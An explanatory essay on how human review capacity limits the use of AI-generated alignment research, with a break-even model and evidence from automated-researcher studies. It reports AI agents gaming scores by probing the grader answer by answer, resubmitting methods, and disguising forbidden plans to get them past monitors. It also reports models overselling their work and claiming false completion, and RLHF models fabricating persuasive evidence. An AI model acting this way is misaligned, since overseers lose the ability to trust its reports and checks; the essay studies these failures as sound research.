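# Enlarging human review capacity for AI-generated alignment research

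## Why does AI alignment research need human checking?

Alignment research is work on making AI systems pursue what their developers and users intend, and on testing whether they do. AI companies such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind do much of it, alongside universities, non-profit groups and government bodies such as the UK AI Security Institute. Some researchers develop training methods that make a model less likely to deceive or flatter its users. Others design tests for such behaviour, study a model's internal computations, or argue about whether a company can safely release a given system.

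Until recently, people did nearly all alignment research themselves. Now there are automated alignment researchers, AI agents that propose, run and write up alignment research with little human help. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, report that their agents produced far more methods than a person could inspect by rerunning them. The scarce resource is then review capacity, the amount of research that qualified people can check to a stated standard in a given time. How much review capacity a piece of research uses depends first on how a reviewer could tell that it is right.

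### Three kinds of research

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith, in *Can we safely automate alignment research?* (2025), sorts research into three kinds according to how people evaluate it.

In "number-go-up" research the main question is whether a score improved. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) describes an example. The researchers wanted to know how well a strong model can learn from a weaker "teacher" model, as a stand-in for people who may one day have to supervise AI systems more capable than themselves. They scored each training method by the "performance gap recovered":

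performance gap recovered = (trained strong model's score − weak teacher's score) / (strong model's best achievable score − weak teacher's score)

A method scores 0 if the strong model is no better than its teacher, and 1 if the strong model reaches the best performance it is capable of. Two human researchers reached 0.23 in seven days, and nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 reached 0.97 after five more days. Anyone can tell from these scores which result is better without understanding either method.

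One agent raised its score on maths problems by ignoring the teacher and telling the strong model to choose whichever answer came up most often. Anthropic disqualified that entry and concluded that people have to inspect methods as well as results.

Carlsmith's second kind is "normal science". One of his examples is an experiment in which Betley and colleagues trained language models on insecure computer code and found that the models became misaligned more broadly. No single score shows whether that finding is correct or what explains it. A reviewer has to ask whether the experiment was good, whether the explanation fits the other data, and what else it predicts, and can then test the prediction. Carlsmith thinks people have a fairly strong record of evaluating this sort of work, and credits experimental feedback and formal methods such as mathematical proof. Alignment researchers even have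 some advantages over biologists, since they can examine a model's behaviour and internals and run experiments at computer speed.

Reviewers have to evaluate "conceptual research" mostly by thinking and arguing. Carlsmith's examples include a 2019 analysis by Hubinger and colleagues of "learned optimization", the possibility that training produces a model whose own objective differs from the one its developers trained it on. Readers at the time had to judge the analysis mostly by following the argument. Work belongs in this category if there is no good way to check it, regardless of how much insight it took to produce. Einstein's relativity was a great conceptual breakthrough, but Carlsmith does not count it as conceptual research because physicists could check it against mathematics and observation. Some early hypotheses about deceptive AI left the category when more capable models made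 them testable. Where no such checks exist, as in much of philosophy and futurism, disagreements last a very long time, and Carlsmith considers the record of evaluation in these fields weak.

### From producing research to reviewing it

In 2022 Jan Leike, who then led alignment work at OpenAI, proposed building an AI system good enough at alignment research, and well enough aligned, to help people solve the rest of the problem, a more modest goal than solving alignment outright. Carlsmith uses Leike's term for such a system, "alignment MVP" (minimum viable product), and requires it to safely do every cognitive task in alignment research at least as well as top human experts. Building one cannot be harder than building an aligned superintelligence, an AI far more capable than any person, and Carlsmith thinks it is much easier.

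OpenAI's *Our approach to alignment research* (2022), which Leike wrote with John Schulman and Jeffrey Wu, predicted that human researchers would spend more and more of their effort reviewing the AI's research and less on producing their own. This saves labour only if reviewing research is easier than producing it. The three believed that it was "substantially easier", especially with AI assistance, but the results they cited came from simpler tasks, such as finding flaws in summaries. They also warned that the plan could fail because a model capable enough to help with alignment research might already be too dangerous to use.

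Carlsmith, in *AI for AI safety* (2025), describes a "sweet spot" in which AI systems are capable enough to greatly improve people's ability to develop AI safely, evaluate its risks and hold back when necessary, but not yet able to disempower humanity given the countermeasures in place. Better countermeasures raise the upper limit of this range. Carlsmith is unsure whether the range exists, and worries that AI progress could pass through it too fast for people to use it.

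The lower edge for alignment research is the usefulness threshold, the lowest capability level at which an AI's alignment research is worth more than the checking it needs and the harm from errors that get through. This is a lower bar than Carlsmith's, which requires a radical improvement, but its definition includes the effort of checking. A model that produces some excellent research and a lot of plausible nonsense could fall below the threshold if experts need longer to sort one from the other than to do the research themselves.

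### Why reviewers can trust a colleague more than an AI

One objection is that people already have to recognise good alignment research when other people write it, so the same research should be no harder to recognise when it comes from an AI.

Carlsmith begins his answer by noting that reviewers rarely judge research by its content alone. He distinguishes output-focused evaluation, which examines the work, from process-focused evaluation, which examines whoever or whatever produced it. For example, a physicist can read a string theory textbook and check its claims, while someone who cannot follow the physics can still ask about its peer review and the reputations of the professors who wrote it.

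Most judgements rest partly on the work itself and partly on what is known about whoever produced it. A detective believes an alibi partly because the story is detailed and consistent, and partly because few people could invent so much consistent detail. If the suspect were a superintelligence, the same story would be much weaker evidence. Similarly, a manager's code review might catch every honest mistake but miss a bug that the programmer had hidden on purpose. The review is still adequate, provided the manager has good reason to think that the programmer is not hiding bugs.

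Alignment researchers usually have good reason to think that a human colleague is trying to get the right answer, but they have less reason to think so of an AI. In *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* (2026), Ryan Greenblatt of the AI safety organisation Redwood Research reports that Anthropic's Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6 often oversold their work, played down problems and stopped early while claiming to have finished. Greenblatt would consider a human colleague who behaved like this "pathologically dishonest". This behaviour raises the usefulness threshold, because a model that behaves this way must be more capable, and therefore riskier, to be as useful as one that doesn't.

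This is mostly one researcher's experience on unusually long and difficult tasks, and both models have since been succeeded by newer ones. Greenblatt gave about a 70% chance that the specific problem would shrink greatly within a year. But he thought a similar problem would very likely persist on tasks where experts disagree and no program can check the answer, which are the tasks where a reviewer would most like to trust the author.

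Researchers can also gather process-focused evidence about AI. Carlsmith suggests training a model on easy physics problems, testing it on harder ones that people can still check, and using the results to predict how it will do on problems people can't check. Methods for reading a model's internals might show whether it is trying to deceive. The physics test stops working, though, if a model covertly pursues its own aims and behaves well wherever it expects people to check. While process-focused evidence remains weak, reviewers have to rely more on examining the output itself, which takes longer.

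### Hard-to-supervise tasks

Close reading helps only if the reader can tell good work from bad. Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026), in *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think*, call a task "crisp" if success is verifiable and experts reliably agree on it, as with proving a theorem, and "fuzzy" if it lacks clear success criteria. Many fuzzy tasks cause no trouble, such as recognising a bus in a photograph, which people can do even though nobody can write down exact rules for it. A task is hard to supervise if it lacks clear success criteria and human judgement on it is also systematically flawed. Reviewers then tend to err in the same direction, so their mistakes do not simply cancel out.

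Deciding what a safety test shows is one such task. Suppose a company wants to know whether a new model would behave well given a real opportunity to do serious harm. It cannot test this by giving the model that opportunity, but its researchers can run honesty tests, experiment on weaker models, or look for signs of deception in the new model's internals. Somebody then has to decide how well the results predict what the model would do with a real opportunity, and that inference can be wrong even if every experiment was flawless.

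The difficulty arises again when people combine many results into an overall safety assessment, a judgement of how likely an AI system is to be safe. Bowkis and colleagues argue that such assessments could contain serious errors that no reviewer notices, even if no AI is trying to sabotage the research.

In *Alignment is not solved* (2026), Leike is fairly optimistic about how much of alignment research can be measured. He points out that researchers have found ways to measure progress in several areas, for instance by having one AI try to provoke another into misbehaving while a third grades the result. He also says that decisions that depend on research taste take up only a small fraction of his team's time. But he admits to little progress on hard, fuzzy tasks after working on them for a good part of a year. Bowkis and colleagues respond that even tasks that look clear-cut involve many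 small judgement calls, such as which behaviours to test for and how to read an ambiguous transcript.

The evidence so far is mixed. When Anthropic tried its agents' best method on Claude Sonnet 4, using its production training set-up, it found no statistically significant improvement. The agents' metric, performance gap recovered, had measured progress on two small models exactly, but it was a poor guide to whether the method would help a model that people use. This was only one trial of one method, and the later methods of Chen and colleagues kept working on models up to 4.7 times larger than the ones their agents had trained. A good metric saves reviewers a great deal of time, but someone still has to judge whether it measures the right thing.

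### What an accepted error can cost

Reviewers in every field let errors through, and most sciences recover because later work exposes those errors. Nineteenth-century physicists widely believed in the luminiferous aether, a medium thought to carry light waves, until the Michelson–Morley experiment of 1887 and Einstein's special relativity in 1905 led them to abandon it. Physicists could safely be wrong for that long because nobody had to make an irreversible decision that depended on the aether.

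In alignment research, people may act on a wrong conclusion before anyone corrects it. A company with an overoptimistic safety assessment may deploy a misaligned system. If the company also uses AI to do its alignment research, that system may then help assess its successor.

*Automating alignment may be harder than automating capabilities*, by a researcher at the UK AI Security Institute, describes the problem as a trade-off between direct feedback and safe feedback. Giving a new drug to a patient is the most direct way to test it, but the patient may die. Testing it in a petri dish is safe, but the result may not carry over to people. Researchers who try to make AI more capable can get feedback that is both fairly direct and fairly safe. They train a model and run the benchmarks, and if the results are bad, they have lost some money and can try again. The direct test of whether a superintelligence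 is aligned would be to deploy it and see whether a catastrophe follows.

This argument applies only to errors that reach a decision about deployment, and many never will. If a training method fails to work on larger models, somebody will probably find out the next time they try it, having wasted only some computing. The argument is also weaker if AI capability grows in small steps, because each model would then be a decent guide to the next, and mistakes would be more likely to surface before they do much harm. In 2022, OpenAI expected a fairly continuous transition but warned that a sudden jump could make most of the lessons from earlier models useless. Nobody can currently rule out such a jump, which is a reason to check alignment research more than physics or benchmark-driven engineering.

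### Five ways to enlarge review capacity

Five measures might increase human review capacity, though most of the evidence about them comes from scientific peer review, software security and mathematics. AI companies and funders could recruit more expert reviewers and support them better, with pay, training and time. They could publish AI-generated research openly, so that people outside the organisation that produced it can look for mistakes. They could offer error bounties, which are payments for finding verified errors in research. They could set reproducibility requirements, under which a study counts only if it includes the data and code others need to rerun it and check the reported results. And they could give reviewers better tools, including AI systems that flag the steps in an argument or experiment most likely to be wrong.

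## How could better review make weaker AI useful?

All five measures reduce the resources that review takes, make it more accurate, or both. Better review lets people get value from an AI that is wrong more often, and so from a less capable one. A simple calculation shows roughly how this works, using made-up numbers because nobody has measured the real ones for alignment research.

### A break-even model

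Suppose a share p of an AI's research outputs is sound. Reviewing one output costs C. A sound output passes review with probability s and is then worth V. An unsound output passes with probability f, the false acceptance rate, and then does harm L, perhaps because a company relies on a safety test that doesn't work. Nobody uses outputs that fail review, so they do no good or harm.

On average, reviewing an output yields p × s × V in useful research. It costs C for the reviewer's time, plus the expected harm from accepted errors. Reviewing therefore pays when

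p s V > C + (1 − p) f L

Sound and unsound outputs cost the same to review, so C equals pC + (1 − p)C. Substituting this, and collecting everything to do with sound outputs on the left, gives

p (s V − C) > (1 − p) (C + f L)

and rearranging gives the break-even condition:

p / (1 − p) > (C + f L) / (s V − C)

The left-hand side is the odds that an output is sound. If one output in three is sound, the odds are 1 to 2, or 0.5. On the right, C + fL is the average loss from an unsound output, and sV − C is the average gain from a sound one. If sV is smaller than C, reviewing produces a net loss even when every output is sound.

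Let V = 100, C = 5, s = 0.9 and f = 0.2. A review costs a twentieth of what a sound result is worth, and reviewers wrongly reject 10% of sound outputs and wrongly accept 20% of unsound ones. For high-stakes work, such as evidence that a model is safe to deploy, let L = 200. The break-even odds are (5 + 40) / (90 − 5), or about 0.53, so at least about 35% of outputs must be sound. For low-stakes work, such as an idea for a training method that somebody will test again before using, let L = 10. The break-even odds fall to 7/85, so at least 7.6% of outputs must be sound.

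### Cheaper review and more accurate review

The usefulness threshold is a level of capability, so the calculation also has to relate capability to soundness. Suppose the odds of soundness double with each fixed step of capability. An AI whose outputs are 20% sound (odds of 1 to 4) would reach 33% after one step, 50% after two and 67% after three. If better review halves the break-even odds, an AI one step weaker becomes useful. In general, the threshold falls by a number of steps equal to the base-2 logarithm of the ratio of the old break-even odds to the new.

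| Change to review | Break-even p, high stakes (L = 200) | Steps saved | Break-even p, low stakes (L = 10) | Steps saved |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 35% | – | 7.6% | – |
| Halve the cost C | 33% | 0.12 | 4.9% | 0.68 |
| Halve the false acceptance rate f | 23% | 0.85 | 6.6% | 0.22 |
| Halve both | 20% | 1.04 | 3.8% | 1.04 |

Cheaper review matters most for low-stakes work, and more accurate review matters most for high-stakes work. When L is 200, an average unsound output costs 45 units, 40 from accepted errors and 5 from review. When L is 10, it costs 7 units, 2 from accepted errors and 5 from review. With these numbers, the two improvements are worth the same when L is about 27, roughly a quarter of the value of a sound result.

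More accurate review is different from stricter review. A reviewer can halve the false acceptance rate just by demanding more before accepting anything, but will then reject more sound outputs too. If s falls by half along with f, the AI becomes less useful, because the break-even point rises from 35% to 38% for high-stakes work and from 7.6% to 13% for low-stakes work.

Nobody has measured how large a step is for alignment research, or whether the odds of soundness rise this regularly. If AI developers took six months to advance one step, halving f would make AI useful for high-stakes work about five months sooner, and halving C about three weeks sooner. If a step took two years, halving f would bring that forward by about 20 months.

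The starting value of f is probably too low. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026), a survey of research by groups of AI agents, describes an experiment in which 203 peer reviewers found about a third of ten major errors, and 68% failed to notice that the results did not support the conclusions. A reviewer who misses two errors in three might still reject a paper with ten errors, but would accept many papers with only one. With f at 0.68, the break-even point for high-stakes work is 62%.

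### Why not use the research unreviewed?

Doctors have long used the same calculation to decide whether to test a patient. A doctor who suspects a disease can do nothing, treat at once, or order a test and treat only if it comes back positive. The test costs money and may harm the patient, it misses some sick patients, and it leads the doctor to treat some healthy ones. *Determining the Optimal Sequence of Multiple Tests* (Böttcher and Felder, 2025) traces the main part of the calculation back to Peirce, who used it in 1884 to value tornado forecasts. In 1980 Pauker and Kassirer derived a "test threshold", the lowest probability of disease at which testing is better than doing nothing. The formula is identical to the break-even condition above, with a sound output in place of the sick patient and using the research in place of treatment.

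Pauker and Kassirer also derived an upper threshold, above which the doctor should treat without testing. In research, the equivalent of treating without testing is to use everything the AI produces and accept the mistakes. This is better than discarding everything when pV > (1 − p)L, so 67% of outputs must be sound for high-stakes work but only 9.1% for low-stakes work. Review therefore makes AI useful almost two steps earlier when the stakes are high, and less than a third of a step earlier when they are low.

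Review remains worthwhile as long as the harm it prevents, (1 − p)(1 − f)L, exceeds its cost, C, plus the value of the sound outputs it wrongly rejects, p(1 − s)V. With the numbers above, this holds until 91% of outputs are sound for high-stakes work, but only until 17% are sound for low-stakes work. Halving C widens the low-stakes range from 7.6–17% to 4.9–31%.

A doctor can usually estimate how common a disease is, and how often a test is wrong, from earlier patients whose diagnoses were eventually confirmed. To make the same estimates for reviewers, alignment researchers would need a collection of AI outputs already known to be sound or unsound. They can build one for work with a clear measure of success, but on hard-to-supervise tasks the people who label the examples may make the same mistakes as the reviewers being tested. A developer might then believe that more than 91% of an AI's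 outputs were sound when only 60% were. The stakes can also be hard to know in advance, because a minor result may later become part of an overall safety assessment.

### What scarce reviewers do to the cost

The cost of a review, C, includes the reviewer's pay and, if there are too few reviewers, the value of what the reviewer would otherwise have done with that time, such as reviewing another output.

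Suppose a strong AI produces more high-stakes outputs than reviewers can read, and half are sound. Reviewing one yields 0.5 × 0.9 × 100 in useful research and lets through 0.5 × 0.2 × 200 in expected harm, a balance of 25 before paying the reviewer. A reviewer who spends that time on a weaker AI's output gives up the 25, so the cost C is effectively 25 instead of 5. This raises the weaker AI's break-even point from 35% to 50%, so its research isn't worth reviewing until it is as reliable as the stronger AI's. Hiring more reviewers would bring C back down towards 5, even if nobody read any faster.

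AI companies already have far more material than people can review. Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues (2026), in *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies*, use Anthropic's published figures to estimate that its automated monitors flag about 100,000 transcripts of AI activity a week. People review about 50 of them, or one in 2,000, after AI systems have filtered and summarised the flags. These reviewers look for misbehaviour rather than judge whether research is sound, so the figures don't directly measure how much work it takes to check a paper. They do show how companies respond when a human step becomes the slowest. Pistillo and colleagues also cite Anthropic's estimate that sessions with its model Claude spend around 80% of their time waiting for a person. They expect competition to push companies to hand more of the reviewing to AI.

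*Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) gives two reasons why checking stays expensive as AI work becomes cheap. People may have to wait a long time to find out whether a result was right, and experts who can judge it cost more to hire as they become scarcer. Checking can then cost more than it is worth even where it is technically possible, and companies have a growing incentive to use AI output without checking it.

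The break-even model shows the same narrowing. At C = 5, reviewing high-stakes work is worthwhile when between 35% and 91% of outputs are sound. At C = 25 the range shrinks to 50–79%, and above about C = 47 review is never worthwhile. A developer must then either use the research unreviewed or not use it, and a developer in a hurry may well use it even when that is the worse option.

Science has long managed a milder version of this shortage. *AI-Augmented Science and the New Institutional Scarcities* (2026) describes peer review as a way to ration qualified attention, in which a few readers sort claims before the rest of a field spends time on them. Journals can do this as long as papers take much longer to produce than to read. An AI that writes a hundred papers overnight removes that limit on how many papers reach reviewers.

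### Errors that become harder to spot

So far the calculation has held f fixed as AI improves. But f could fall if more capable AI writes clearer papers or helps people check them. It could also rise if developers train an AI on reviewers' verdicts, since this will tend to remove the mistakes that reviewers notice and leave the ones they don't. Bowkis and colleagues expect this kind of pressure to concentrate errors where reviewers miss them.

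In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested whether RLHF makes a model's mistakes harder for people to catch. RLHF, or reinforcement learning from human feedback, trains a model to produce answers that people would rate highly, usually with an automatic substitute for the human raters. Evaluators had three minutes to judge a model's answer to a question about a long passage, or ten minutes to judge a computer program. On problems that the model got wrong both before and after RLHF, the rate at which evaluators accepted the wrong answer rose from 41.0% to 65.1% in one question-answering experiment, from 46.7% to 70.2% in another, and from 29.6% to 47.9% for programs. RLHF hardly improved the models' accuracy. After training, the question-answering models fabricated more convincing evidence, and the programming model wrote tangled code that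 passed the few simple tests people tried.

In all three experiments f grew by a factor of 1.5 to 1.6, which would matter a great deal if it held for research. If f rose from 0.2 to 0.32 while the odds of soundness doubled, the break-even point for high-stakes work would rise to 45%, and the rise in f would cancel about 0.6 of the step the AI had gained. If f doubled, it would cancel about 0.9 of the step.

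But there are serious doubts about the measurements. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll examined the code and found major bugs that, in their view, made the training unrealistic and unusually easy for the models to exploit. They fixed the problems, reran only one of the experiments, and found no evidence for the original claims. They acknowledge in *Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF* that their evidence "is not comprehensive". ICLR, a leading machine-learning conference, published the original paper in 2025. If the critics are right, that paper is itself an example of a false acceptance in alignment research, and the three figures are a poor basis for predicting how f will change.

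f could also rise because reviewers put less effort into checking. *Delegation and Verification under AI* (Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi, 2026) models a worker who decides whether to hand a task to an AI and how much effort to put into checking the result. More effort catches more errors, but with diminishing returns. The worker weighs personal gains and losses, which may be smaller than the employer's. A rational worker can therefore check less than the employer would want, even without being lazy or trusting the AI too much. For some workers, a better AI makes this problem worse.

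This could happen if a reviewer shares fully in the credit for sound results but bears only half the harm from accepted errors, so that L is 100 for the reviewer and 200 for the company. Reviewing every output is then worthwhile for the company until 91% are sound, but for the reviewer only until 83%. Between those two points, a reviewer who follows this incentive approves everything without checking, and f jumps from 0.2 to 1.

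Huang and colleagues also find that a small difference in someone's ability to check work can abruptly change how much they delegate, because in their model the best choice is almost always to delegate a task fully or not at all. Break-even points in general have this effect, so a measure worth 0.12 steps may make no difference to most AI systems, yet turn one just below the threshold from a waste of reviewers' time into a useful source of research. Huang and colleagues' results are mathematical and don't show how many alignment reviewers are close to such a threshold.

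Adding a second reviewer could lower f. If the second reviewer checked everything the first passed, and their mistakes were independent, only 4% of unsound outputs would pass both reviews. The break-even point for high-stakes work would then fall from 35% to 16%, even after accounting for the extra reviews. The improvement would be much smaller if the reviewers shared the same blind spots.

### Institutions or intelligence?

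More capable AI raises p, the share of outputs that are sound, while better review changes C, s and f. People disagree about whether weak AI or limited review holds alignment research back more.

*Intelligence Is Not the Bottleneck*, a position paper at the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML), argues that structural barriers hold back alignment research more than a lack of intelligence does, and that useful progress depends on building institutional capacity. It criticises what it calls the "big" version of the case for automated alignment research, which holds that AI capability limits alignment research, so the research will speed up as AI becomes more capable and more dangerous. Some researchers and forecasters conclude that most alignment work will happen in a critical period of six to twelve months, which the paper calls a critical error.

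In the break-even model, a team that can do 50 reviews a week will accept about 16 sound results if 35% of the outputs it reads are sound, and 45 if all of them are. Beyond that point, making the AI more reliable doesn't increase the number of accepted results unless developers stop reviewing. A more capable AI might still produce more valuable results, and a better-written paper might take less time to check, but writing more research no longer increases the amount people can safely use.

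*Automation collapse* makes a related argument about research that people validate through experiments. If people use tests to establish that an AI-designed alignment method is safe, they have to do much the same safety work as for a method designed by a person. The AI saves them only the work of inventing the method.

Some experimental evidence also suggests that organisation can matter more than ability. *When Do Institutions Beat Intelligence?* (2026) compares the effects of better rules and additional intelligence on groups of language-model agents. A group can have all the information it needs and still fail to act on it, for example because its members have poor incentives or no good way to decide which reports to admit. Better rules helped more than additional intelligence when they removed an obstacle that intelligence alone did not. However, several of the test environments were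 artificial, and groups of AI agents are not AI companies. The study also finds that neither approach is better in general, which is a weaker conclusion than the ICML paper's claim about alignment research.

By contrast, *What Alignment Research Automation Should We Expect?* (David Demitri Africa, 2026) argues that capability still limits the most important parts of the work. AI is rapidly taking over technical execution, but Africa thinks it cannot yet replace human judgement in turning a vague worry about alignment into a precise question, checking that the question captures the worry, and choosing which directions matter. In March 2026, Africa thought this was unlikely to change within 18 months. If Africa is right, even perfect review of an AI's answers would achieve little, because the AI would be answering the wrong questions. In the break-even model, V would be small.

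Some evidence suggests that this limit is moving. Pistillo and colleagues report Anthropic's estimate that Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August 2026, up from less than 1% in February. In one Anthropic project, AI agents designed every experiment and people did little except set the direction. Neither the estimate nor the project shows that AI can choose good directions for alignment research.

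Chen and colleagues provide evidence that AI is already capable enough for some alignment work. Their agents developed training methods for ten kinds of failure, including deception and flattery, and the best methods significantly reduced the failures while largely preserving the models' general abilities. All ten had public benchmarks or automated tests, and the researchers warn that the results may not carry over to open-ended research that is hard to supervise. A good benchmark makes C small and f low, so weaker AI would probably become useful first on problems that have one.

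Carlsmith thinks limited capability is probably a temporary obstacle. He expects that an AI able to escape human control could also do alignment research at the level of top human experts. Developers would therefore probably have an AI with that research ability for some time before any loss of control. They might still fail to get good research out of it. One possible reason is that alignment is a young field, with few examples of excellent work to train on and few experts who can give feedback. More reviewers would help with this too, because their verdicts could become training data. Spending on review might then raise p as well as lower C, though training on verdicts also risks teaching the AI which errors reviewers miss.

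So the ICML paper's claim is most convincing for research that AI can already do but people struggle to check, and Africa's is most convincing for choosing what to research. A company could test whether stronger AI or better review helps more by giving its existing reviewers a stronger AI's research, giving a larger or better-equipped team the original AI's research, and seeing which change produced more results that were sound and valuable for the same money. It would have to do this early, because if most alignment work really did happen within six to twelve months, there would be little time to recruit and train reviewers once that period had begun.

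## How good is the AI research that reaches reviewers now?

The break-even model depends on the share of an AI's research that is sound, and nobody has measured that share for alignment research as a whole. Two studies from August 2026, both relying mainly on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8, give a rough idea. Claude did well at research where a program could score every attempt, but badly where experts had to judge whether it had answered an open question.

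### Research with a score

Chen and colleagues gave their agents ten alignment failures to fix. One was sycophancy, in which a model gives in to a user's mistaken belief. Another was obeying "jailbreaks", prompts that disguise a harmful request. Five agents worked on each failure in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each agent read the literature, proposed a training method, used it to train a small model for about 30 minutes and received a score. It then posted the result to a forum that the other four could read, and tried again.

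The score came from three to five safety benchmarks per failure. For each benchmark, the researchers calculated the fraction of the gap that a method closed between the untrained model's score and a perfect score, which is similar to performance gap recovered. They combined the fractions with a geometric mean, which multiplies them together before taking a root, so a method that closes none of the gap on one benchmark scores zero overall. They also disqualified any method that significantly lowered the model's scores in maths, general knowledge or following instructions.

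Scores rose for all ten failures. To check whether the agents had only learned to score well on these particular benchmarks, the researchers had kept one more benchmark per failure hidden from them. The top-scoring method beat the untrained model on all ten hidden benchmarks. The methods chosen for further testing also reduced nearly every failure in Petri, an automated audit that tests a model in simulated conversations designed to provoke misbehaviour. Using several benchmarks seems to have mattered, because the improvement didn't generalise when agents optimised against only one.

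These results describe the best of about 150 scored methods per failure, so they are weak evidence about a typical method. This may not matter to a reviewer, because a program had already ranked the attempts and a person could start with the few at the top. Even if most of the agents' ideas had been useless, they would have wasted little of anyone's time.

The researchers also collected 30 ideas from 28 people with an average of 2.5 years in AI safety, each of whom had written a paper on at least one of the failures. Contributors had up to eight hours to develop an idea. The ideas covered seven failures. After an average of 6.4 hours of searching, the best AI method beat the best human one on all seven. On three of them, no human idea both improved the combined score and preserved the model's general abilities.

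Chen and colleagues don't treat this as a direct comparison between the people and the agents, for two reasons. The people submitted an idea without seeing how it scored, while the agents could revise theirs repeatedly. The highest of 150 noisy scores is also likely to be partly luck.

The researchers' other test of human ideas is more informative. They started 30 new runs from the human ideas, and these did about as well as 30 runs in which the agents chose their own direction. An agent cost around $4 an hour, while the researchers paid people $150 an hour. Where there is a good way to score results, many cheap attempts may therefore make up for the lack of an expert's starting point. People still had to choose and validate the benchmarks.

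### Making the methods checkable

Across all their runs the agents proposed 1,601 methods. To make these easier to check, Chen and colleagues required an agent to write a short paper before training anything. The paper had to explain the motivation, cite at least five earlier works, and describe the training objective, data and settings. The system then froze the text and published it alongside the result, so the agent could not invent a new rationale afterwards. This is a form of preregistration, the practice of committing to a study's plan before seeing its results.

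Two automated monitors had to approve the code before it ran. One, another copy of Opus 4.8, looked for forbidden shortcuts such as training on benchmark questions or copying answers from a stronger model. The other compared the paper with the code and rejected the method if the two differed in any important way or if the paper omitted anything a reader would need to repeat the run. If the agent edited its code after approval, it had to apply again.

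A reader of one of these papers can be fairly confident that it describes what the agent did. That removes one of the slowest parts of reviewing machine-learning research, working out from the code what happened. Reviewers still have to judge whether a benchmark measured the right thing and whether a method would work elsewhere, because the monitors did not.

The methods grew more complex over the course of a run, according to ratings by another Claude model, but among methods from the same stage, the more complex ones did not reliably score higher. A reviewer could therefore spend extra time on parts that add nothing. The agents also tended to converge on similar methods. For sycophancy, 98% of methods trained the model on its own non-sycophantic answers. A reviewer who understands one of these methods needs less time to understand the others, but a flaw in the shared approach would affect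 nearly all of them.

After the runs, monitors confirmed cheating in about one in forty methods. In most of these cases, the agent resubmitted the same method hoping to score higher by chance, which one agent described in its reasoning as "just a lottery on a fixed-quality model". In a few, the agent disguised a forbidden plan to get it past the reviewing monitor. The study reported none of these methods. The true rate of cheating may be higher, since monitors can miss it, especially if an agent tries harder to hide it.

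The version of the study on Anthropic's blog claims more than the paper does. The blog post is titled *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*. The paper's title drops "reliably" and limits the claim to "well-characterized" failures. The blog post also describes "an objective benchmark, not a fallible human" deciding whether a fix works, while the paper refers to "pre-specified benchmarks or evaluations". The paper's wording is more accurate, because fallible humans picked the benchmarks and language models graded some of the answers.

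Chen and colleagues also tried a harder and more realistic task, using an AI to align a slightly more capable one. Claude Sonnet 5 wrote training data for an early version of Opus 4.8 that had not yet been through most of Anthropic's alignment training. Sonnet 5 tested more than 50 solutions in about 60 hours. The best used around 2,400 examples and reached an alignment score of 65% on Petri, compared with 72% for the released version of Opus 4.8. The score covers only the ten failures that Sonnet 5 was trying to fix, so a model could score well and still be misaligned in other ways.

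### Results that did not carry over

Even when their results can be clearly scored, AI agents can find methods that work poorly on other tasks. In Anthropic's earlier project, agents used a set of chat conversations to look for ways to train a strong model with a weaker teacher. The researchers then tried the two best methods on maths and computer code. Anthropic reports that the first recovered 0.94 of the performance gap on maths but only 0.47 on code. The second recovered 0.75 on maths and made the model worse on code.

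Wen, Qiu and colleagues explain in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* that the second method relied heavily on the strong model's initial guesses, which were much less accurate for code than for maths. A reviewer could have predicted this problem by understanding the method, but not from its score on chat conversations alone.

The failed trial on Claude Sonnet 4 is also weaker evidence against the agents' best work than Anthropic's summary suggests. The summary says that the company tried its agents' most effective method. The researchers' full write-up calls it "one of" the top-performing ideas and identifies it as a method that had scored 0.78, well below the record of 0.97. The method improved Sonnet 4 by half a point, which was within the noise, and the researchers suspect that they extracted the model's initial judgements too crudely. However, nobody has shown that the method with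 the record score would have done better.

The agents also found ways to cheat that none of the researchers had predicted. They could submit answers to a scoring program as often as they liked, but could not see the correct answers. Some agents changed one answer at a time and checked whether the score went up, which meant the new answer was right. Limiting the number of submissions stopped this only when the limit was about ten across hundreds of hours of work.

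Other agents exploited accidental patterns in the maths and coding data. The researchers had set aside harder questions to catch methods that worked only on familiar ones, but these questions contained the same patterns, so methods that exploited them still passed. A hidden test is much less useful to a reviewer if it shares the flaws of the visible one. Wen, Qiu and colleagues therefore recommend testing AI-generated methods on entirely new datasets.

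### Research without a score

Most research has no program that can score it. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) took the central question from each of two papers that other researchers had submitted to NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, but had not yet made public. An Opus 4.8 agent had six days to write its own paper on each question, with rented processors for experiments, full web access and $3,000 of credit to pay for the model. The original authors then graded the agent's papers as they would conference submissions.

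Kirgis and colleagues call this a shadow evaluation. The agent could not look up the answer, and the graders had spent months on the same question.

The first question was whether researchers can separate a language model's "personas", its stable patterns of behaviour, into traits and control them by changing the model's weights. This is close to alignment research because personas can affect whether a model cheats or takes actions nobody authorised. The second was about models that make predictions from tables of data. The agent had to design an alarm for when such a model becomes less accurate because new data differ from the old.

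The agents handled the engineering well. They fixed broken processors, ran hundreds of experiments and produced complete papers. But both graders rejected the papers, with scores of 2 and 1 out of 6.

In the second paper, the agent tested several signals from inside the prediction model, found that none worked, and concluded that no internal signal would. Viet Nguyen, who graded the paper, called this conclusion "a huge leap". It did not follow from the results, but the agent had run the experiments and reported them honestly, so neither rerunning the code nor searching for fraud would have revealed the error.

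Kirgis and colleagues identify five recurring failures. The agents had poor judgement about what counts as good enough evidence, and drew broad conclusions from small, hand-picked or artificial datasets. When AI reviewers criticised the design of an experiment, the agents added caveats instead of finding a creative fix. They rarely abandoned an approach that wasn't working, and both gave up their most ambitious goals within ten hours and never fundamentally changed course afterwards. They managed their resources badly, leaving more than half of their credit unspent. They also gradually lost track of their instructions, so both papers ran over the conference's nine-page limit, which alone would have got them rejected without review.

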